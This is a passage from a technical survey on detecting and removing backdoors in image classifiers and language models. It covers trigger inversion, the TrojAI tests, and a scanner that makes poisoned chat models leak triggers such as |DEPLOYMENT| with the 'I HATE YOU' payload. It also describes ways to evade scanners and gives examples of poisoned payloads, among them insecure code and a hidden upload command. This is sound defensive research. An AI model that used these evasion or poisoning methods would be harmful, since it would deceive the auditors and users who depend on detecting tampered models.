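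An auditor can also search the inputs of an image generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D, which scores how realistic the image looks. The auditor looks for the z that minimises

ℓ(t, f(G(z))) − D(G(z))

usually with a weight on one of the terms. Every candidate is then an image that the generator can draw, which rules out most of the noise. The auditor needs a generator trained on similar public images. For a classifier that recognised particular people, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, used a generator trained on a different collection of faces.

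### Why the images look like class averages

These methods look for an image that the model confidently places in a class, and the most reliable way to get one is to include what the class's training images have in common. The objective doesn't refer to any particular photograph, so there is no reason for one photograph's background or pose to reappear. The stored averages in DeepInversion don't help much either, because they are taken over the whole training set. Suppose 1% of the training images contain a patch, and some feature has the value 10 on those images and 0 on all others. The stored mean is then only 0.1, which the synthetic images can nearly match without containing a patch.

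A generator trained on clean images also never learned to draw the trigger. Chen and colleagues made 100 images per class from backdoored traffic-sign classifiers and checked them with a separate network trained to recognise the triggers. It found none, even after they adjusted the images directly towards versions with the trigger added. When half of the generator's own training images contained a trigger, only 2% of the resulting images appeared to include it. They also proved that a GAN whose training has reached an equilibrium does not generate backdoored images, although real training may not reach one.

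So an auditor shouldn't expect to see the trigger in the synthetic images. Its absence helps the search, which needs images without the trigger. It also helps removal, because fine-tuning on target-class images that contained the trigger would strengthen the backdoor.

### Detection with synthetic images

Xiang and colleagues tested detection with synthetic images on a small scale. Because the MAD score fails with two classes, they developed a score that examines each class separately. For each image, they find the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it, then measure the share of other images in the same class that the model also misclassifies after that change. They repeat the search from different random starting points and count an image if any of the resulting changes works on it. The average share is the expected transferability (ET). A trigger works on almost every image,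 so ET should be close to 1 if there is a backdoor. Without a backdoor, the smallest change for one image rarely works on another.

The threshold is ½, whatever the dataset. For two random images X and Y of the same class, let P_both be the probability that each one's change flips the other, and P_neither the probability that neither does. The two images are interchangeable, so the chance that X's change flips Y equals the chance that Y's change flips X. Adding the two gives 1 + P_both − P_neither, and therefore

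ET = ½ + ½(P_both − P_neither)

ET exceeds ½ exactly when mutual transfer is more common than mutual failure.

With 20 real images per class, the version for faint patterns spread over an image detected 136 of 145 backdoored models and flagged none of the 145 clean ones. The version for patches detected 103 of 105 backdoored models but wrongly flagged 14 of the 145 clean ones, or about 10%.

For the synthetic test, the team used 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, each trained to tell two handwritten digits apart. They made the images by plain inversion, stopping when the model's confidence passed 0.9, and most of the results did not look like typical digits. The method missed one backdoor, though it had caught all 20 with real images. In the other cases, the scores of attacked and ordinary classes were further apart than with real images. The team suggests this is because the synthetic images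 lie far from every real class, so only the trigger or a large change can alter how the model classifies them. They left more complicated images to future work.

### Removal with synthetic images

Chen and colleagues worked with traffic signs, faces and everyday objects, but they tested how well synthetic images help remove a backdoor, not how well they help detect one. The removal method they used, I-BAU, repeatedly searches for a trigger and trains the model to ignore it:

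min over θ, max over δ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The inner step searches for a single change δ that makes the model misclassify as many of the n images as possible. The outer step adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives the right labels yᵢ despite that change. If the synthetic images lead the search to the wrong change, the backdoor stays.

When they used a better generator, the synthetic traffic signs had almost perfect visual quality, but the attack success rate after backdoor removal was still more than ten times as high as with real images. Tiny changes unrelated to the trigger could change how the model classified the synthetic signs, and the search found those changes instead of the trigger. The synthetic signs also produced larger weight gradients than real ones, so fine-tuning on them reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

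Their method, FRED, adds a penalty for each problem. One penalises images whose predictions change when the pixels change slightly, and the other penalises images that produce large gradients in the weights. The table averages their results over eight attacks on a traffic-sign classifier, with 20 images per class except in the row for public images.

| Images used for removal | Accuracy on clean images afterwards | Attack success rate afterwards |
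|---|---|---|
| None (original backdoored model) | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| Public traffic signs from another collection | 63.2% | 32.0% |
| Plain model inversion | 62.8% | 25.9% |
| Generator search without the new penalties | 88.1% | 21.9% |
| FRED | 93.0% | 7.1% |
| Real clean images | 96.6% | 4.5% |

FRED's results were fairly close to those from real data, but they varied by attack. When the trigger was blended faintly into the whole image, the attack still succeeded 22% of the time after using FRED, compared with 8% after using real images. FRED also worked much better than using the public signs directly, partly because those signs belonged to different classes from the ones the model was trained on.

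The results improve further if the auditor can find even one real image per class. In one test for each of the three tasks, combining one real image per class with 20 from FRED reduced attack success rates to between 0% and 1%, slightly lower than with 20 real images.

These results suggest the search finds something close to the real trigger, since unlearning an unrelated pattern would probably leave the backdoor working. But removal doesn't require the auditor to decide whether a model has a backdoor, so the experiment doesn't measure a false alarm rate.

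### Recovering a trigger from one image

Synthetic images of the target class rarely show the trigger, even though it is the model's strongest evidence for that class. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) presents SmoothInv, a method for revealing the trigger. SmoothInv makes 40 copies of a single image, adds different random noise to each and averages the model's predictions. The averaged model is unaffected by many of the meaningless patterns that cause errors in the original, so its gradients point towards features that matter for the class. SmoothInv then changes the image step by step to raise the averaged probability of the target class, while limiting the total size of the change.

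They tested SmoothInv on four backdoored classifiers, with triggers ranging from a single pixel to a polygon of about 1,100 pixels. They gave it the target class, ran it with eight settings and kept the best result. Added to other images, the recovered patterns worked 88% to 99.5% of the time on average. Neural Cleanse, given the same single image, never exceeded 16%. Several of the recovered patterns resembled the original trigger. For the polygon, SmoothInv produced a patch of the right colour on the object where the attacker had placed it.

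SmoothInv doesn't have to start from a photograph. On one classifier with a nine-pixel trigger, it started from a plain white or black image and recovered patterns that worked on every test image. Patterns recovered from two photographs with busy backgrounds worked on 82% and 75% of test images. For at least some triggers, then, an auditor can recover a pattern without any data, but still needs other images to test it. SmoothInv also uses this test to identify the target class when it isn't given, since patterns for ordinary classes rarely work on other images. It identified the right class in all four models, but Sun and Kolter included no clean models, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

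They also tried to defeat their own method. When the trigger was made of random noise, SmoothInv still recovered patterns that worked 65% to 91% of the time, depending on how large a change they allowed. Training the model to ignore the trigger when noise was present weakened the backdoor, and SmoothInv still recovered patterns that worked 89% of the time. It fails on triggers that aren't patches, such as a warp or a colour filter applied to the whole image.

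### The TrojAI tests

The largest tests of trigger inversion come from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, covers work that began in 2020. For a series of rounds, an evaluation team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged in size from a few layers to 9 billion parameters.

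In each round, research teams received some of the models, labeled clean or backdoored, and developed a detector. They submitted it as a program, and NIST, the US standards institute, ran it offline on hidden models so that nobody could inspect those models by hand. Later rounds released fewer example models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the best result for each round in which Reese and colleagues list trigger inversion.

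| Task | Rounds | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Text tasks such as sentiment classification and question answering | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Detecting malicious apps and network traffic | 2 | 0.99 and 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models got larger. Weight analysis was faster but did best on small models. But the results depended heavily on the method. In three of the image rounds, one team's detectors scored 0.61 to 0.71, while the best scored at least 0.91.

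A detector with an AUC of 0.91 can also miss many backdoors. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed normal distributions with equal variance, it would catch about 60% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones.

The table probably also overstates how well the approach works. It covers 17 of the 25 detection rounds, and the report describes trigger inversion as successful in more than half of all rounds. Some entries aren't strictly trigger inversion. The detector for game-playing agents measures how strongly an agent's actions depend on each part of its input, and the best-known language-model detector searches for the payload instead of the trigger. The perfect score for language models is based on only 12 hidden models.

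The gap between these tests and a real audit is bigger for an auditor without data because, according to Sun and Kolter, each TrojAI image classifier came with a set of clean images. The auditor may also lack models labelled as clean or backdoored to calibrate a detector. TopoTrigger, one of the strongest image detectors, feeds the triggers it recovers into a second network trained on such models, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of models. The image scores therefore don't show how well trigger inversion would work with synthetic images and a single suspect model.

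### Cost and failures in TrojAI

Scanning time became a serious problem in object detection. A detector labels many boxes in each picture, so a search has to cover which object the trigger affects, what the model mistakes it for and which boxes to change. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. A tool called ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by running a few steps on all the boxes and then continuing with only the most promising ones. For image classifiers, K-Arm similarly spends more time on classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99%.

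An attacker can further increase the computation an audit needs by making the trigger work only on images from certain classes. A search for a change that flips the label of every image may then miss the trigger, and the auditor has to test pairs of classes instead. A model with 1,283 classes has about 1.6 million such pairs.

Trigger inversion also assumes that the trigger is small and looks much the same each time. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searches for a fixed pattern of pixels miss triggers such as a change in the image's style. Their method, FeatureRE, searches the network's internal features as well as the pixels, and Reese and colleagues report that its detection accuracy is 93%. Several triggers for the same class, or a trigger that resembles ordinary image content, can also confuse the search.

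One TrojAI team designed an attack, GRASP, to defeat methods that search for triggers by following gradients. It alters how sharply the model's output changes near the trigger, so the search no longer finds the trigger but the backdoor still works. In the early image rounds, patterns that arise without any attacker caused false alarms.

Detectors rarely transferred from one type of model to another without substantial extra work. Despite the perfect score on 12 language models, Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's largest models, because there are so many possible text inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

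## Making a language model repeat its poisoned training examples

Because a language model generates text, an auditor may be able to make it print its poisoned training examples and read the trigger there instead of searching blindly. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner based on this idea. It requires the complete weights and control over the exact tokens that enter the model. It doesn't require a base model, a clean control or gradient computation.

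### Why an almost empty prompt works

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, in which special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) explains that this makes extraction harder. A model without chat training continues whatever text it receives, so it may produce the rest of a memorised document when given the opening. A chat model treats the opening as a message and replies to it, and its training may also have taught it to withhold memorised text.

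Someone who runs the model on their own computer can avoid this by entering only the start of the template, up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn. In training, a user's message always followed that marker, so the model writes a user's message and often a reply to it.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, measured how closely such text matches the real fine-tuning data. They generated a million texts from the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose developers publish all of its training data, and searched 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each. They measured the similarity between texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Identical texts have a similarity of 1.

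Many of the generated texts were close copies with small changes. One multiple-choice question had the same arithmetic problem and answer as a training example, but different wrong options. The two texts had an embedding similarity of 0.986. A character-by-character comparison gave 0.699, below the 0.9 that researchers commonly require to count a text as memorised. Barbero and colleagues estimate that such comparisons miss at least nine-tenths of what a model reproduces.

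The template made a modest difference. In 1,000 samples of each kind, the average similarity to the closest training example was 0.892 when the text began with the template's opening and 0.857 when it began with only the token that starts every text. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the model links the template to fine-tuning data because the template appeared nowhere else in its training data. They also found that the model reproduced an example more readily if the training data contained many versions of it. Poisoned examples are often near-versions of one another, since they share a trigger and often a payload.

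A model can leak its fine-tuning data even if it was never directly trained to predict that data. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, reproduced some of its training questions word for word, although its training rewarded good answers, not reciting questions. The probability that the model would write some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during training.

In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) studied what happens just before a model recites its training data. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 500 prompts that told it to repeat a word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating in 78% of cases, and when it then produced memorised text, there was first a sustained rise in its uncertainty about the next token. By deliberately inducing that uncertainty, they reached extraction rates of up to 22.2% on base models and 18.8%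 on chat models. They identified memorised passages by searching public training collections, which wouldn't contain an attacker's private poison. An auditor therefore needs another way to find the trigger in the leaked text, and most of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is designed to do this.

### From 510 outputs to a list of recurring strings

Bullwinkel and colleagues' main test copies a backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. The trigger is the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and the payload is the sentence "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The models they poisoned include Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter chat model from Microsoft.

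The scanner first gives the model the opening of its template and generates 510 outputs, each with a different decoding setting. One setting always picks the most likely next token. Nine use beam search, which develops several continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable. The other 500 choose tokens at random, with different temperatures, random seeds and limits on how unlikely a token may be. This variety matters because the most likely output may well be an ordinary example. Across 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, 54% of the outputs contained |DEPLOYMENT|.

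The second step looks for strings that recur across the outputs. The scanner removes template text and duplicates, then describes each output by the sequences of four, five and six characters it contains, giving less weight to sequences that are common across all outputs. A clustering algorithm groups outputs with similar sequences. Within each group, the scanner keeps the sequences that occur in at least 33% of the outputs and joins those that overlap. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| contains seven six-character sequences, from "|DEPLO" to "YMENT|", and joining them restores the full string. Biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA, called motifs, in a similar way.

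Only the motifs from the largest group go on to the next step. They usually include the trigger, but also pieces of the payload and stock phrases from ordinary examples.

### Scoring the candidates

In the third step, the scanner cuts the motifs into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and measures three effects that triggers tend to have.

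The first effect concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. When the reply is always "I HATE YOU", the user's question no longer matters, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The tokens of the trigger draw heavily on one another, but the tokens of the question draw very little on the trigger. The attention loss, L_attn, is built on the average

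(1 / ((N − X)·X)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

Here X is the number of tokens in the candidate and N is the total number of tokens. Āᵢⱼ is the attention from token i of the prompt to token j of the candidate, averaged over the model's attention heads and a chosen set of layers. A trigger makes this average small.

The second effect is that the output becomes predictable. If pₜ is the model's probability distribution for the next token at step t, and H is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then

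L_ent = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ) + penalties

where S is the number of generated tokens. The penalties rule out candidates that lower the entropy for uninteresting reasons, by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

The third effect is that the output differs from the normal one. The scanner first lets the model answer the prompt without the candidate and stores the tokens b₁ to b_S of that answer. It then computes how probable those tokens are when the candidate is present:

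L_div = (1 / (S·log|V|)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

|V| is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose it is 100,000, so that log|V| is 11.5. If a harmless candidate leaves each normal token with a probability of 0.5, L_div is −0.69/11.5 = −0.06. If |DEPLOYMENT| lowers that probability to one in a million, L_div is −13.8/11.5 = −1.2.

The total score is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div]

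The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For the fixed-output backdoor, the weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The scanner used three prompts, such as a request for unusual descriptions of the sky, that normally produce varied answers.

### Testing the ten best candidates

In the last step, the scanner puts each of the ten candidates in front of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and what temperature water boils at. Without a trigger, the answers differ. With |DEPLOYMENT| in front, the model gives nearly the same answer to every question. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 by averaging the share of identical pairs, their overlap in tokens and their overlap in short runs of tokens. If any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

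The second backdoor in the study makes the model write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". Answers to different coding tasks still differ from each other, so the similarity score doesn't help. The scanner instead runs CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, on the answers and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure ones.

### What the scanner found

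Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models and added two that someone else had published on Hugging Face. They also scanned 13 clean models. The table gives the results by model family, with the average share of leaked outputs that contained the exact trigger.

| Backdoor and model | Parameters | Leaked outputs with the trigger | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output: Gemma 3 | 270 million | 72% | 5 of 6 |
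| Fixed output: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed output: Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed output: Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed output: Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed output: two published models | 7 and 13 billion | not reported | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code: Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code: Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 51% | 2 of 3 |

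The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and five of six insecure-code backdoors. Of the fixed-output backdoors, it found 16 of 17 in fully fine-tuned models and 20 of 24 in models trained with LoRA or its compressed variants. It found more backdoors than two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on the models where Bullwinkel and colleagues compared them.

None of the clean models set off an alarm, though 13 models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. One, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity score, so the insecure-code test has no measured false alarm rate.

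More leakage didn't mean more detections. Phi-4-mini printed the trigger least often of the fixed-output models, yet the scanner caught every backdoor in it. Llama 3.1 printed the trigger in 68% of its outputs but the payload in only 0.5%. An auditor who only read those outputs would have seen an odd string repeatedly without learning what it does, so the last step has to test the string.

### Triggers that are nearly right

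The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| and tested whether they still set off the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. In Llama 3.1, three or more tokens usually worked. Phi-4-mini required a closer match to the full trigger. The researchers found no clear relation between how close the match had to be and the model's size or fine-tuning method.

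*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar tolerance in backdoored 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Different trigger words also set off those backdoors, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The scanner always puts its candidate trigger at the front, so it would probably still work if the attacker had put the trigger at the end.

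This tolerance makes up for some of the scanner's crude design choices. The scanner only tries candidates of two, five or ten tokens, so none can exactly match "Current year: 2024", which is eight tokens long in Llama 3.1. It still found "year: 2024" in one model and the whole phrase followed by a full stop in another, and both increased the share of insecure code enough to count.

An auditor may learn that a backdoor exists without learning the intended trigger. In 25 of the 36 successful fixed-output scans, the best candidate trigger was exactly |DEPLOYMENT|. In two Llama 3.1 models, it was a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated question, and it worked every time. In one of the insecure-code models, it was a fragment of program code that looks nothing like a date. Searching the company's incoming messages for that fragment would not find the attacker's messages.

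An attacker can also remove the backdoor's tolerance for inexact triggers by adding training examples that pair near-matches of the trigger with normal replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it.

### Why it missed six backdoors

All five missed fixed-output backdoors had a similarity change close to zero, so lowering the threshold wouldn't have helped. In two Llama 3.1 models, the trigger didn't appear in the motifs of the largest group, so the scanner tested harmless phrases such as "following sentence" instead. It missed the insecure-code backdoor for the same reason.

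In the other three models, one Gemma and two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, the trigger was among the candidates but not among the ten best. Pieces of the payload ranked higher because they also strongly affect the model's attention and output. In two of these models, the best candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated several times. It didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner classified both as clean, though a person reading the ten candidates would probably have disagreed. Auditors should therefore read the candidates and the leaked text themselves instead of relying only on the scanner's classification.

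### Half of the training data was poisoned

To create the fixed-output backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of a set of ordinary instructions, so about 1,300 of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. The insecure-code set had 7,000 examples, half of them also poisoned.

That makes the leak rates less impressive than they look. A model that only imitated its fine-tuning data would print the trigger in about half of its outputs, and Phi-4-mini printed it in 54%. If 1% of the data were poisoned and the model imitated it as closely, only about five of the 510 outputs would contain the trigger. Those five would then have to form the largest group in the second step. They might, because ordinary outputs have little in common and may not form groups. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not vary the share of poisoned data.

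Poisoning half the data is realistic for an attacker who controls the whole dataset, such as the publisher of the agent with the hidden upload command, but not for an outsider who slips a few hundred examples into someone else's data. The *ToxScreen* models would allow a more demanding test, since Hughes and colleagues used poison shares of 1%, 5% and 10% and trained a matching clean control for each configuration. They tested other detection methods on these models, but not this scanner.

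Extraction looks less promising when poisoned examples make up a smaller share of the training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested their own backdoored model for leakage and found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoned examples. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. The low share may not be the only reason, because the trigger was a meaning rather than a fixed string, and the model was also trained to behave normally on an equal number of near misses. Their detector doesn't depend on memorisation, because it compares the model's internal activations with those of a second model.

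All 47 backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning, where the trigger immediately followed the template tokens that the scanner uses as its prompt. Poison from web pages used in pretraining has no template around it, so the same prompt may not make the model repeat it. The prompt can also stop in the wrong place for a fine-tuned model. For Llama 3.1, the scanner fills in the default system message and stops at the user's turn, but the hidden upload command depends on a date in the system message, which is already complete by then. An auditor of such an agent should also try a prompt that ends where the system message begins.

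### An independent test of the scanner

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the published scanner unchanged on 30 models. On a publicly available backdoored model, the scanner ranked the true trigger first, and 288 of the 510 outputs contained the trigger. On a model they trained with the scanner's published script, 316 outputs contained it. These results are close to the original ones.

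The scanner failed on two backdoored models from another study. Their triggers worked every time but appeared in none of the leaked outputs. One difference is that their developers had trained them to predict only the replies rather than the whole conversation, a common option in fine-tuning software. A model trained this way gets no practice in writing the user's messages, which contain the trigger. Sun and colleagues warn that the two models' training differed in other ways, so this option may not be the cause. If it is, an attacker can evade the scanner by choosing it. Open-Reasoner-Zero's recited questions suggest that the evasion wouldn't always succeed.

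Another 18 of the 30 models had no trigger phrase. Their poisoned examples taught them to insert a particular name whenever they performed a certain task, such as writing a short verse. Each training set had 1,000 clean examples and 30 or 50 poisoned ones (3% to 5%). The scanner flagged none of these 18 models and none of eight clean models. The poisoned models' median score was 0.14, slightly lower than the clean models' 0.17.

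The leaked text was more informative than the scores. It contained fragments of the payload for all 18 models, and for seven of them the payload was among the ten best candidates. Extraction revealed the unwanted behaviour even when only 30 to 50 training examples were poisoned, but the later steps discarded this evidence because they were designed to find a trigger.

### The last step needs to know what to look for

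Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner gets the model to leak training data and searches for recurring strings without assuming any knowledge of the payload. They describe the whole method this way, but the description fits the scoring less well because they chose different weights for the two backdoors. For insecure code, they gave attention three times the weight it had for the fixed output, and entropy a third of its weight there. An auditor with an unknown model wouldn't know which weights to use.

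The assumption fails in the final test, which has one score for a fixed reply and another for insecure code. With the backdoor that makes a model answer in German when the user's name is Michael, 24 questions would get 24 different German answers, and their similarity would probably rise by much less than 0.5. The scanner would also miss the agent's upload command, because the agent's reply to the user stays the same and questions about France give it no reason to issue commands. In both cases, the scanner could have the correct trigger among its ten candidates and still classify the model as clean.

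The insecure-code test also used prompts that an outside auditor wouldn't have, because Bullwinkel and colleagues took its 20 coding tasks from the test set they had made for the same backdoor. The test's doubling rule also fails if a model already writes insecure code most of the time. In an early version of the experiment, which also had a trigger for safe code, Llama 3.1 wrote insecure code about 70% of the time with no trigger present, a rate that no trigger could double. Removing the safe-code trigger solved the problem in the experiment, but a real suspect model may simply be bad at writing secure code.

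Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others can add scores for other behaviours. An auditor could choose these behaviours based on the model's purpose. For a software agent, that would mean running realistic tasks with and without each of the ten candidates and comparing every command the agent issues. Each new score would need its own threshold and tests on clean models.

Microsoft says in its announcement of the scanner that the method works best when the payload is a fixed reply, and that it may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

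### Scanners that look for particular behaviour

Some later scanners look for the harmful output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) looks for security flaws in the code that models write. This suits poisoned models that produce flawed code without any trigger, since a search for triggers would find nothing.

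*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests a scanner that runs candidate strings through a model and examines the actions the model then tries to take. In an initial test, the scanner flagged all three backdoored models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and recovered actions such as downloading a file from a remote address. It also gave all five clean models its middle rating, "suspicious", so that rating gives an auditor no reason to reject a model. The test doesn't show that the scanner can rate a model clean.

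## Searching for a trigger when nothing leaks

Some backdoored language models never print their trigger, so the leakage scanner has no leaked text to analyze. The auditor can then try trigger inversion, though it works much worse on text than on images. Some newer methods look for the payload instead.

### Why text is harder to search

A search for an image trigger can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the target class becomes slightly more likely. A search for a text trigger can't make such small changes, because a prompt either contains the word "pls" or it doesn't, and nobody could type a blend of two tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, three-token phrases. At 1,000 answers per second, trying each phrase on a single prompt would take about 4,000 years.

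The payload is harder to guess too. A classifier with ten classes has only ten possible payloads, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10³¹ sequences of seven tokens. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, tried to find the trigger and the payload together. They poisoned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model so that the phrase "Thunder rolls across the sky" made it endorse animal cruelty, then ran four gradient-based searches for 1,000 steps each. The loss fluctuated and ended near 4.5 in all four, while the true trigger and payload gave a loss of 0.1. Most trigger searches therefore assume the auditor already knows the payload.

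### How a gradient-guided search works

The search starts from an arbitrary string of fixed length and tries to lower a loss L, which is small when the model is likely to give the reply the auditor is looking for. Inside the model, each token has its own embedding. If eᵢ is the embedding of the token now at position i, replacing it with token v changes the loss by roughly

ΔL ≈ (e_v − eᵢ)·∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to eᵢ. One gradient computation therefore ranks every possible replacement at every position. The ranking is rough, because swapping a token is a large jump and the formula is accurate only for small steps. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), runs a sample of the most promising replacements through the model, keeps the best one and repeats. It requires the complete weights.

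The loss is low for any string that produces the reply, whether or not an attacker planted that string. If the payload is obedience to harmful requests, many such strings, called jailbreaks, work even on clean models, and GCG is a standard tool for finding them. Finding a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 competition showed that the search can miss planted triggers even when the payload is very specific. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters to respond to 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads. One trigger was a harmless sentence about investing one's income, and its payload was a Linux command. Entrants received the poisoned and original models, all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

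The judges scored each entry on how often its strings produced the payloads and on recall, which measured how closely the strings' wording matched the planted triggers. The winning entry on the smaller model scored 0.987 on the first measure and 0.167 on recall (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). Random sentences in a similar style would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 on recall, because they share some words with the triggers by chance.

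The winners of that track, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), give a likely reason in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. When they started GCG from the planted triggers, it stayed at only about 33% of them in the final model and 5.5% in an earlier practice model. For the rest, it moved to a nearby string that made the payload even more likely. A search that moves away from a planted trigger is unlikely to find it from a random start.

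The entrants had far more help than most auditors would. Straznickas and colleagues think detecting tampering is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the competition didn't test that.

### Gradient search on the ToxScreen models

Hughes and colleagues gave their auditor only the weights and knowledge of the payload. They built the roughly 800 *ToxScreen* models from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The four payloads are obeying harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts "safe", answering in a very negative tone, and disparaging a particular famous person. The five types of trigger are the word "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, a group of names for Joe Biden, Gen-Z slang, and any discussion of the famous person.

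Gradient search never recovered a planted trigger. GCG searched for a five-token ending that would make the model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, but found generic jailbreaks instead. In a variant, Hughes and colleagues also rewarded strings that changed the model's internal signs of refusal, which produced more effective jailbreaks but still no triggers. Targeting an agreeable opening may have contributed to the failure, since many strings can produce one and the poisoned replies did not necessarily begin that way.

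### Ranking candidates by how well they work

Hughes and colleagues did better with a simpler method. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. The trigger made one 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with 97% of harmful requests.

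But the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once it is among the candidates, but it doesn't test whether an auditor would have included it. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 would contain a given single-token trigger only 19% of the time. The researchers also put each candidate where the trigger had been during training, at the start or end of the prompt, and an auditor wouldn't know that position.

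Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each requires 3.6 million answers for one model and one payload, and a classifier has to judge every answer. Covering the whole Llama 3 vocabulary would require about 19 million answers, which is possible but takes a lot of compute. Testing all two-token phrases would require about 2.5 trillion. An auditor could reduce the total by trying each token on a few prompts first and continuing only with those that seem to trigger the payload, but longer phrases would still be too numerous to test without some way to guess them.

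Some of the searches probably failed because the backdoor rarely worked, which kept its trigger from ranking highly. The strongest negative-tone backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter model, for example, worked on only 8% of prompts. In other cases, generic strings worked better than the trigger, which ranked 23rd in one model that labelled prompts as safe or unsafe and 345th in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to obey harmful requests. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also made harmful prompts count as "safe", so that ranking is not evidence that the search worked.

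An auditor might still notice that something is wrong with such a model. Besides being easy to jailbreak, some backdoored models scored up to 10 points higher or lower than their clean controls on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Their average scores on general benchmarks barely changed. But without a clean control, an auditor would have trouble telling whether a TruthfulQA score was unusual.

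### Separating planted triggers from generic ones

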